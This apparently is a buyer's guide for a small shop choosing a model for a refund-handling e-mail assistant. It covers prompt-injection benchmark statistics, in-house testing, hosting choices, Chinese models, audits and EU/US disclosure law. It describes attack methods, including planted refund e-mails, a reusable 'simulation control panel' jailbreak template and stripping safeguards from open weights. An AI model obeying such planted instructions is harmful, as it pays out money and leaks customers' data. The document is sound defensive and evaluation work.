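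A fixed benchmark and attacks by professional testers can rank the same two models in opposite orders. On the fixed Gray Swan benchmark, Claude Mythos 5 had a lower attack success rate than Claude Sonnet 5 (2.6% against 5.9%). Anthropic also had professional testers attack both models as browser agents in 129 environments, with the company's extra safeguards switched off. Those attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.9% against Sonnet 5. The browser setting explains part of the reversal, but a buyer who relied on the benchmark would have picked the model that did worse as a browser agent.

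The same could happen to the shop. Birch's 2% came from 1,000 prepared e-mails. If a patient fraudster found a wording that worked on Birch 30% of the time and sent it 200 times in a month, the shop would lose about $3,000, not the $200 it had calculated.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The earlier calculation for 50 e-mails can be applied to any number of attempts. If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At the 0.5% attack success rate measured for Opus 4.5 in the competition, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. For the 200 hostile e-mails that the shop expects each month, the probability is 63%.

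The same formula shows how little a perfect score proves. If the shop sends 300 hostile e-mails and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. The usual upper bound is the rate at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound after n attempts with no successes is 3 divided by n, so 1,000 attempts exclude a rate above 0.3%, and 100 attempts exclude only a rate above 3%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's zero successes in 949 trials are compatible with a rate of up to 0.3% for that one message. As Reflection points out, they give no bound for any other message.

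Real attack attempts aren't independent, and published results show how far they depart from independence. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test with especially strong attacks, in which Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time on a single attempt. The table compares the measured results from that test and the first 2026 round with the results expected if attempts were independent.

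| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured values are all lower because an average rate mixes easy and hard targets. If a model resists every attack in nine scenarios and fails half the time in a tenth, the average attack success rate is 5%. The formula predicts that ten attempts at each scenario will break about four of the ten, but they will break only one, because all the failures occur in the same scenario. The rise from 57% to 80% in CAISI's early tests fits this pattern, since 25 independent attempts should have raised the rate to nearly 100%.

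But attackers learn what works, which raises their chance of success. In the Gray Swan competition, successes against several models suddenly came faster once somebody had found a good technique and people began to reuse it. One template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A fraudster who gets one undeserved $50 refund will send the same e-mail again from another address rather than go back to random wordings, and his next attempt may have a 50% chance of success instead of 0.5%. So for the shop, the 63% is too high if the model has no weak spot in this task and too low if it has one that somebody finds.

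Clean results are also weaker evidence when the tests are related to one another. If the shop makes its 300 hostile e-mails by rewording ten basic ideas, and the model's reaction depends mostly on the idea, then the shop has run closer to ten tests than 300. The upper bound after ten clean tests is 26%. Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", made a similar point about an assistant that had survived 6,000 attempts. By the rule of thumb, its failure rate should be below 0.05%, but he still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

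### Why two scores are rarely comparable

Even two tests of the same kind of attack can differ in ways that affect the scores more than the models do, often in their use of filters. Gray Swan asked suppliers to switch theirs off for the competition. In the benchmark of early 2026, the Claude models ran without extra safeguards while the competitors ran on their public services, which may have had some, so the comparison probably doesn't favour Claude. CAISI tested the US models with their suppliers' filters on and GLM-5.2 without any, because customers would normally get them that way. This is a fair comparison of products, but some of the US models' advantage may come from the filters. Mythos 5's 29.7% as a browser agent fell to zero when Anthropic turned on its strongest safeguards. In the tests for the later Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic included a filter that can hand a request to the older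 Opus 4.8, so those results partly reflect that model.

Security scores for open-weight models in particular can depend on the host. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran a compressed version on its own servers, and it warns that security results could differ on Z.ai's own service or another host. If the shop buys access to an open-weight model from a cloud company, the published score may come from tests of a somewhat different system.

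The success rate also depends on what is counted. When Shade attacked Opus 5 in 40 programming scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the scenarios. A supplier could truthfully report either 0.56% of attempts or 33% of scenarios. In the Gray Swan competition, participants could try an attack and see the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 3.2% success rate counts all these tries. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions instead would give 12.8%.

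Automated judges also disagree. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that covers many kinds of agents, counted 19.6% of attacks as successful when a language model judged them and 15.4% when fixed rules did. Neither figure is clearly right, because a rule can miss a harmful action that takes an unexpected form, and a language model can mistake a suspicious reply for a harmful one. This is less of a problem for the shop, because its payment records show whether a refund went out.

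Low ability can look like robustness in large models as well as in the tiny ones mentioned earlier. In Reflection's tests, the planted message worked on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra only 1.2% of the time in one environment and 4.6% in the other. But without any attack, Nemotron completed just 61% of the ordinary tasks in the first environment and 22% in the second. *INFUSE* may show the same effect in GPT-5-Nano, a small model that the attacks compromised 8.4% of the time, compared with 26.3% for the full GPT-5. Any attack success rate should therefore be reported with the share of normal tasks that the model completes.

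The word "security" covers more than one thing. In the same month that CAISI found GLM-5.2 harder to hijack than other open-weight models, F5 Labs described its security as weak. Both may be right, because a model can be hard for outsiders to hijack and still be very willing to help a malicious user. CAISI itself noted that GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building software exploits. The shop cares mostly about hijacking, so a leaderboard that mainly measures whether a model will help malicious users is of little use to it.

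VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta publish about prompt injection and found that they use different tests, so buyers can't compare their figures directly. Anthropic publishes more failures than most, including the one in the headline, a 31.5% hijack rate for Opus 4.8 as a browser agent before safeguards engaged. A buyer who compared only the worst figure in each report would mark down the supplier that had tested hardest.

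### The case for Llama 2

*Security Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models* (Onitiju and Vakilinia, March 2026) shows how a careless reading of scores can mislead. The researchers sent 2,000 hostile prompts to each of five models. The prompts succeeded 11.9% of the time against Meta's Llama-2-70B, 21.5% against Claude 3 Haiku, 23.4% against GPT-4, 24.8% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 29.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper recommends Llama-2-70B "for maximum security" and suggests that its open weights may have helped make it safe.

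The two researchers collected jailbreaks from public forums, social media and code repositories, and varied the wording to produce more. They used a fixed set of prompts, not adapted to any model. With 2,000 prompts, the 11.9% figure has a nominal margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, but the real uncertainty is larger because many of the prompts are variants of one another. The set also covers only attacks that users send directly to the model. It doesn't include attacks hidden in e-mails that an assistant with functions has to process, which are the ones that matter for the shop.

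Llama 2's low attack success rate may be partly due to lack of ability. The model dates from 2023, and a number of the prompts hide their request in an encoding such as Base64, which the model has to decode before it can obey. Llama 2 refused 56.2% of the prompts, fewer than Claude 3 Haiku did. If refusals and successes don't overlap, about 32% of its answers were neither, and the only other model with such a high share was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is also old. Some of those answers may have been confused. Onitiju and Vakilinia didn't measure how well the models handle legitimate work, so their data can't show whether lack of ability lowered Llama 2's rate.

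The results for individual types of attack are even weaker evidence. The paper warns against GPT-3.5 Turbo because "privilege escalation" prompts, which try to override the model's instructions or reveal them, worked on it 100% of the time, compared with 0% for Llama 2. The five models' rates are 0%, 25%, 25%, 75% and 100%, as one would expect if only four prompts were used. If there were four, Llama 2's 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 53%.

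So the recommendation doesn't follow from the evidence. Llama 2 would be a poor choice for the shop anyway, since it can read only about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) at a time and its developers didn't train it to call functions. The paper's other advice, to put defences around the chosen model and test regularly, is sound and doesn't depend on the ranking.

### What to run on one's own application

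A model's general score can be a poor guide to how well it resists attack in a particular application. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested five models in an application that processes compliance documents, with attacks hidden in the documents. Claude Sonnet 5 failed 10.7% of the time on average, although Gray Swan's Shade had succeeded against it in only 0.3% of attempts in programming tasks. Four types of attack, including attempts to override its instructions or extract data, succeeded between 0% and 5% of the time. Other types must therefore have succeeded far more often, and the application's owner could not have learned which ones from any public benchmark.

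The shop should therefore test its whole assistant, not just the model. The test copy should have the same model version, host, standing instructions and filters as the planned assistant, but be connected to invented customer accounts and a refund function that moves no money. The assistant fails if it issues a refund that the order record doesn't justify, looks up someone else's account, or includes another customer's address in a reply. A short program can reliably check for the first two failures. Addresses are also easy to detect if the invented ones are distinctive.

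The test should also include genuine complaints, perhaps 200 of them, so that the shop can tell whether the assistant is safe only because it refuses every refund. Reflection measured ordinary tasks as well as attacks when it added a short paragraph to its agents' instructions, telling them to treat anything in a retrieved text as data and never as orders. On GPT-OSS-120B, the success rate of the planted message fell from 32.5% to 5.2% in one environment, while the share of ordinary tasks completed dropped by only about one percentage point. Adding such a paragraph takes very little effort, and the shop should do it before it starts, though Reflection tested it only against the one fixed message.

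The shop should try known attacks first, because they take almost no effort, and reject any model that falls for them. It should then test the remaining models with attacks adapted to the assistant by an employee with a few days to spare, a hired tester or another language model that rewrites its e-mails after each failure. The shop might allow 200 attempts for each of the three kinds of failure. It should develop the attacks on one set of customer messages and measure the best of them on another, as CAISI does. Otherwise, the results will mostly show how well the attacks fit the messages they were developed on. The shop should then repeat each successful e-mail about 50 times to see how often it works, since one that works 40 times could empty the refund budget, while one that works once is only a nuisance.

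Results for the three failures should stay separate. In CAISI's early tests, attack success rates varied widely across five malicious tasks, and so did the harm. The average didn't show that attacks often succeeded at one of the worst tasks, downloading and running a hostile program. A combined rate of 3% would mean something very different to the shop if the failures were disclosed home addresses rather than $50 refunds.

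Several open-source tools can save work, though none of them is ready to test the shop's assistant as it stands:

- AgentDojo-Inspect is CAISI's extended version of AgentDojo. It offers simulated office, travel, chat and banking environments and adds tasks such as stealing a database or sending phishing e-mails. The shop would have to build its own environment in it. AgentDojo's default attack is the message that Reflection used, and several current models now resist it almost completely, so passing it means little.
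- Gray Swan's competition kit contains the scenarios and the judging software but leaves out most of the attacks. The public part consists of 95 attacks that beat Qwen and failed against every closed model in the competition. Anyone who runs them on one of those closed models should expect a score close to zero, because that is how Gray Swan selected them. The company runs the full set on request.
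- Prompt Siren, which *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) lists among its references, is a workbench for developing and testing attacks, published in Meta's research repository. It is closer to what an adapted test needs, but someone still has to connect the application and judge whether the attacks are any good.
- Petri, from Anthropic, lets one model play a user over a long conversation while another grades the outcome. Reflection adapted it to simulate malicious users. It suits jailbreaks better than planted e-mails, and its grades carry the usual uncertainty of a language model acting as judge.

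A company the size of the shop is usually short of people who are good at inventing attacks. In the Gray Swan competition, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The organizers found five groups of closely similar attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and each of the four groups that covered the most scenarios was the work of a single person. If the shop's own staff fail to break the assistant in 600 attempts, a more skilled attacker might still succeed, so the shop would do well to pay someone more experienced to try before it raises the refund limit above $50.

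## Is it safer to call a model through an API or to run its weights?

The shop's tests show how its assistant behaves on the day of the test. Who can read the e-mails afterwards, and who can change the model or switch it off, depends on the host. (An assistant built into help-desk software uses one of the three arrangements below as well, but the software vendor picks it.)

| | Supplier's API | Another host's API | In-house |
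|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the data | The supplier | The host, but not normally the supplier | The buyer and, in principle, any company that rents it the machines |
| Who maintains the filters | The supplier | The host, if it offers any | The buyer |
| Who patches the serving software, which loads the weights and answers requests | The supplier | The host | The buyer |
| Who can change or withdraw the model | The supplier | The host | The buyer, though a law can force it to stop |
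| Who can inspect the model | The supplier and any testers it admits | Anyone can inspect published weights, but only the host knows exactly what it runs | The buyer, if it has the skills |

A buyer that runs the model in-house has the most control but must do all the work. Whether this is safer than calling an API depends largely on how well the buyer can do that work.

### The case for running the weights

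Airbnb already has an assistant much like the one the shop wants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), it handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. It uses customized versions of Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and runs on a service provider's machines in the United States.

Buyers who run the weights themselves usually do so to keep their data private. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that even major American companies use Chinese models because they can run them on their own servers, without sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's parent company. A supplier that never receives the e-mails can't leak them or train on them, but the e-mails are still only as safe as the buyer's own systems. The assistant's logs will contain names, addresses and complaints,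 and a small shop's server may be easier to break into than a large supplier's.

The second advantage is a fixed version. Weights on the shop's own disk don't change, so last month's test results still apply as long as the serving software and settings also stay the same. No outside company can switch the model off. When Claude Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days, a company running open weights would have kept working. If a developer tightens its licence terms, a buyer can normally keep using a version it downloaded under the older ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, found that new licences from Chinese developers require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

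A version that doesn't change also keeps its weaknesses. If someone publishes an e-mail that reliably makes Cedar issue refunds, each copy of Cedar stays vulnerable until the company running it acts.

### The case for the supplier's API

A company that downloads a model's weights gets the safeguards trained into the model but not the filters around it, which CAISI calls "system-level" safeguards. These filters can matter more than the choice of model, as they did when Anthropic's strongest safeguards stopped the attacks on Mythos 5 when it ran as a browser agent. A buyer can put its own filters around open weights, but it has to choose, test and update them.

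A supplier also sees attacks on many customers at once. It can recognize a trick first used against another customer, close the attacker's account and add a filter that protects everyone, while its staff work on a better version of the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do little of this for people who run it themselves. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that such developers have no idea how people are using their models.

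The supplier can watch for abuse only if it or its software reads the messages, so a buyer can't have both this protection and full privacy. The protection is also limited because suppliers mainly look for people who want help with things like hacking or weapons. An e-mail that gets the assistant to issue an undeserved $50 refund looks like ordinary customer service to a supplier that doesn't know the shop's rules. The shop therefore needs its own checks on refunds, whether it uses an API or runs the weights itself.

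For a company with no engineers to spare, the supplier's API is usually the safer choice. Using the API adds one more party that can read the shop's messages, but an outside company probably runs its e-mail already. A hospital that has kept its patient records entirely on its own machines would give up much more privacy.

A cloud company that hosts another developer's model offers a middle option. The cloud company patches the software and the model's developer never sees the e-mails, which is attractive if the shop already stores its customer data there. But the host's filters may be weaker than a supplier's own, and the host may serve an altered version of the model.

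### Safeguards that anyone can remove

A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in its weights, so whoever holds the weights can remove it. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a study with FAR.AI in which researchers modified 21 of the most popular open-weight models and got past the built-in protections of all of them. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of doing this to Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing, and Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that some models take only minutes. Many people won't need to do it themselves. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July with labels indicating that someone had already removed the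 safeguards.

This poses little danger to the shop's own assistant. A fraudster can strip the safeguards from his copy of Cedar, but the shop's copy doesn't change, and he can still reach it only by e-mail. The shop does have to make sure that it downloads the original, not an altered copy, and that few people can write to the folder where it keeps the weights. If it trains the model further on its own e-mails, it should repeat its security tests, because that training may weaken the safeguards too.

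Public weights help the fraudster even if he leaves the safeguards alone, because he can try thousands of hostile e-mails on his own copy unnoticed and send the shop only the best one. If he practised on a supplier's API, the supplier might spot him and close his account.

The danger to other people is more serious. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September and found that it wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its safeguards. An attacker may not need to remove them, since GLM-5.2 readily built exploits for CAISI. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports of break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks this autumn, in which the attacker used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

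Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the result is just "an answering machine" and that people needn't use it for harm. An older US government report, NTIA's *Public Safety*, notes that people may also get around the safeguards of closed models. A supplier can respond to a jailbreak on its own service, though, whereas nobody can recall weights from everyone who has downloaded them.

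The shop's choice makes almost no difference to this danger, because the weights are public whether or not it uses them. Attackers can use such models against the shop's website or staff even if its own assistant runs on a closed model. Removable safeguards are therefore a weak reason for the shop to reject Cedar, though they are a strong argument in the debate over which weights developers should publish.

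### The dispute over Chinese models

A company that wants to run its own model will probably consider a Chinese one. Even the House committees, which want American companies to stop relying on these models, found that no American open-weight model offers a comparable mix of price and performance. Critics raise concerns about data, the model's behaviour and the law. Running the weights in-house removes only one of these three concerns.

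A company that uses DeepSeek's own app or API sends its data to servers in China. This was a main reason for the US Department of Homeland Security's order barring DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies. *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes the department's argument that Chinese law gives the security services wide access to companies' systems, so prompts from US officials "could produce actionable intelligence". The order cites DeepSeek's own privacy policy, which is good evidence of where the data goes. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (House Select Committee on the CCP) adds that the data travels through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated as a Chinese military company. There is less evidence that the Chinese state has collected anything from these prompts, as the department wrote only of what "may" or "could" happen.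 *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) points out that some of the privacy concerns could also apply to American models.

Running the weights on machines outside China largely resolves this concern. Even the House committees accept that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when the model runs on American machines, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

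The Department of Homeland Security also warned that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The research it cited found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, but a company that runs the weights doesn't install that app. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that DeepSeek covertly slants its answers to match Chinese government propaganda. That slant would rule the model out for a news service, but it hardly matters for answering complaints about late parcels.

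Weakness against hijacking is more relevant to the shop, and it depends more on the model than on the country, as the contrast between DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests showed. The House Homeland Security Committee objects that ordinary tests may miss some differences in behaviour. This is the hardest objection to answer, because no amount of testing can fully rule out a backdoor. It applies in principle to weights from any country, though a buyer may reasonably think a backdoor is more likely when a government has a motive to plant one and power over the developer.

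**Law and politics.** The current US restrictions mostly concern the government and its contractors:

- A law from December 2025 bans the DeepSeek application from the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The Emerging Technology Observatory notes exceptions for national security and research.
- The Homeland Security order, dated July 24, 2026 and published in October, requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have. It also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek, so an American vendor can't escape it simply by hosting the model at home. Agencies can request exceptions.
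- The Pentagon has barred Alibaba and Baidu from defence contracts since June 30, 2026, as Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reports. Alibaba denies having military ties. A memo from the Department of Defense (2026) makes a temporary exception for one legal provision while a court considers the matter, but keeps the designation for all other purposes.

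None of these rules stops a private company with no government customers from running a Chinese model. The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that the ban may nevertheless influence which models software firms and cloud companies choose. The House committees' chairmen want to go further and keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry accuses the US of "overstretching the concept of national security" and that its commerce ministry calls the measures discriminatory.

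Companies that sell to the US government need to know what is inside their products, which can be difficult. Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship programming model, on a model from China's Moonshot AI, and IANS reports that this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. An earlier order under the same supply-chain law gave contractors only three business days to report a banned product after finding it, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

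China could also cut off access. In October 2026 it proposed export controls that could restrict models with 2 trillion parameters or more. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models above that size. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026), the draft exempts API access and technology that is already public. A company could therefore keep the weights it has already downloaded, but the next version might be available only through an API, which would bring back the concern about data.

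The House committees compare this to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. DoorDash's experience only partly supports the comparison. The delivery company told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take about six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. How disruptive a ban would be therefore depends heavily on how closely a company's software is tied to one model. If Cedar were Chinese, the shop should keep a tested replacement ready and measure how long the switch takes.

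### Which route suits which use

| Route | Suits | Suits poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's API | Assistants that strangers can write to, at companies with few engineers | Data that must not leave the company, and work that can't stop if the supplier withdraws the model |
| Another host's API | Companies that already trust a cloud company with the same data, or that want an open-weight model without running servers | Work that depends on an exact version, unless the host guarantees it |
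| In-house | Confidential records, systems cut off from the internet, and processes that need the same version for years | Companies with nobody to patch the software and maintain the filters |

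## What can a buyer require the supplier to disclose and promise?

If the shop calls Alder or Birch through an API, it can test how the model answers an e-mail, but it can't watch what the supplier does with the e-mail afterwards. It has to rely on the supplier's documents, outside auditors and a contract for that.

### What the documents contain

Suppliers publish some of their documents and show others only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

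| Document | Usually contains | Usually omits |
|---|---|---|
| System card of a closed model | Tests of abilities, misuse and attacks, and a description of the safeguards | Results for the buyer's own task, details of the training data |
| Model card, the description that comes with an open-weight model | Size, licence, intended uses, benchmark scores | Often any security test at all |
| Security certificate | The standard, the expiry date, and which parts of the company an auditor examined | What the auditor found, and how the model behaves |
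| Penetration-test summary | When hired testers attacked the supplier's systems, and how many flaws they found | Details of the flaws, and often the model itself, because the testers mostly attack the website and the API |
| Safety framework | The dangerous abilities the developer tests for, such as help with bioweapons, and the safeguards it plans in response | Everyday risks, such as an assistant that pays out undeserved refunds |

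The shop can check some of this itself. It can read a licence or confirm the maximum input length in minutes, and the body that issued a certificate will normally say whether it is still valid. Checking a published attack success rate takes more work, because the shop has to run its own tests and ask how the supplier set up the published ones.

The shop cannot test whether the supplier deletes messages after 30 days, keeps them out of training, or stops its staff from reading them. For those claims, it needs either an enforceable promise or confirmation from an auditor who has inspected the supplier's internal operations.

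### The AI Controls Matrix and its questionnaire

A buyer can take its questions from the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security measures ("controls") for AI systems maintained by the Cloud Security Alliance. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, has 247 controls, four more than the first version, in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). Thirteen of the controls form a domain on model security, which covers threats such as poisoned models and the theft of weights. The matrix also covers prompt injection, safe model file formats and rehearsing the response to an AI incident.

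The Alliance publishes separate guidance for the model's developer, the cloud company, the companies that build or run the application, and the customer. The shop builds its own assistant, so it has to implement some of the controls itself, however good Alder's answers are.

The Cloud Security Alliance's matching questionnaire, *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), turns the controls into 320 questions, with space for suppliers to justify their answers and give evidence. A typical question is whether the company reviews its audit policies every year. This format suits policies better than defences, because a supplier that filters hostile inputs can truthfully say so whether its filter stops 99% of them or 20%.

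### Self-assessment and audit

Suppliers can publish their answers in the Cloud Security Alliance's public STAR registry. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* sets out the levels of STAR for AI, its programme for AI services. The levels differ mainly in who has checked the answers.

| Listing | Who checks | What the listing tells a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Nobody outside the supplier | The supplier has answered the questionnaire |
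| Level 1 with a "Valid-AI-ted" badge | An AI system that scores the answers | The answers meet the Alliance's benchmarks, for example for completeness |
| Level 2, certification | An outside auditor, as part of an ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 audit | The auditor has assessed the supplier against the matrix |
| Level 2, attestation | An outside auditor, as part of a SOC 2 report | Much the same, in a format that American customers know |

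ISO/IEC 27001 is the main international standard for managing information security. SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a company's controls. The Type II version covers how those controls worked over a period of months and lists the tests that failed, so a buyer should ask for the whole report rather than accept a SOC 2 logo as evidence.

The Valid-AI-ted badge offers less assurance than it may appear to. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the AI system analyses the supplier's self-assessment. It can therefore catch a vague answer but will probably miss a well-written false one.

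Level 2 has also changed. The first version, which the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* dates to November 20, 2025, required a supplier to have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and a passing automated score. An auditor therefore examined how the supplier managed AI in general, but only software examined its answers about the matrix. In March 2026 the Alliance published *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification*, which adds the matrix to the audit. The Alliance's *Submission Guide*, from October 2026, adds that the auditor, not the supplier, must submit the certification.

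Old and new listings may carry the same label. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Zendesk reached Level 2 within weeks of the launch, so under the first version. It also reports that Anthropic and the start-up Sierra had submitted entries by May. Some listings don't concern AI controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) shows a Level 1 self-assessment on the older questionnaire for cloud services. A buyer should therefore open the listing and note the questionnaire, its version and the date.

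Even a real audit covers only what falls within its scope, so a supplier could hold a valid certificate for its offices and customer website when nobody had examined the machines that train the model. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) direct auditors to confirm that the scope includes the supplier's training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. A buyer can also use the guidelines to ask whether the supplier fixed what the last audit found, whether an independent auditor verified the fix, and whether the supplier documents what changed from one model version to the next.

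For defences against hostile inputs, the auditor checks that the supplier regularly attacks its own model and uses the findings, but doesn't certify how often the defences work. Alder could pass every audit in the table and still fail against 7% of the shop's hostile e-mails.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST guidance

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for managing AI inside an organization. A certificate means that an accredited body found policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. The certificate applies to the organization and does not show whether a particular model is secure.

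NIST does not certify suppliers. Its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary advice on governing, identifying, measuring and managing AI risks, so a supplier that calls itself "NIST compliant" is giving its own assessment. The companion profile for generative AI, AI 600-1 (2024), is more useful for drafting a contract. It advises buyers to settle who is liable for incidents, ask for notice of serious ones, and watch for terms that let a vendor reuse the buyer's data.

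Bregkou compares the matrix with ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST documents. ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of the 247 controls, partly covers 97 and misses 5. The NIST documents fully cover 18, partly cover 119 and miss 110. The Alliance measured both against its own product, and the NIST figure is low mostly because the documents have a different purpose. NIST deals with matters like data-centre security in other publications. The annex of ISO/IEC 42001 has only 38 controls, so one broad requirement must often count as covering several specific ones, and a certificate therefore doesn't show that the supplier has put 145 of the matrix's controls in place.

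### What European law requires

*Article 53* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, requires providers of general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) to give documentation to companies that "intend to integrate" the model into an AI system. These companies can therefore ask for this documentation before they buy. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

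The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the documentation, including the model's architecture and number of parameters, its licence, the maximum size of its inputs, what a company needs to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. The list doesn't include attack tests. The supplier must put its evaluation results in a separate file, which it must show to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request but need not show customers. The shop's best argument for seeing the results is that Article 53 requires the documentation to give a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations". A known vulnerability to planted instructions is surely a limitation, but the supplier may reply that the details are a trade secret, which the article also protects.

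Suppliers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. *Transparency, copyright, security*, by the law firm Kennedys, states that signatories must answer disclosure requests within 14 days. They also fill in a standard form and keep it for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

A company that builds its own assistant and runs it in the EU under its own name probably counts as the provider of an AI system, so it can claim the documents. If the company buys help-desk software instead, the software vendor has that right. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, notes that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the law. Even a chain of buyer, software vendor, cloud host and model developer is hard to fit into those roles.

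The Act requires more when a model becomes part of a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the system's provider and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, added AI models to this clause by name in July 2026 and made breaches punishable by fines. It also postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

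An assistant that answers complaints isn't on the list, so the shop can't rely on Article 25 for it. But if the shop used a bought-in assistant to rank job applicants, the shop would become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. The original vendor would have to hand over technical documents, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Anyone planning such a change should first check the vendor's terms for that statement.

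**Bought-in components.** The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers software and devices sold in the EU. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must take care that components from other companies, including open-source ones, don't compromise the product's security. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever maintains the component. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have also had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Under the Digital Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting those of the AI Act.

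These duties apply to the vendor of help-desk software that the shop installs, not to the shop, which sells no software. A model inside that software is presumably a component, but the law often won't cover a model that a supplier offers purely as an online service.

### What US law adds

No US federal law gives private buyers a comparable right to documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline from January 2027. Both laws concern catastrophes, which California defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The shop can read the published documents, and a developer that lies about these risks can be fined, but neither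 law requires a supplier to tell customers that their e-mails have leaked.

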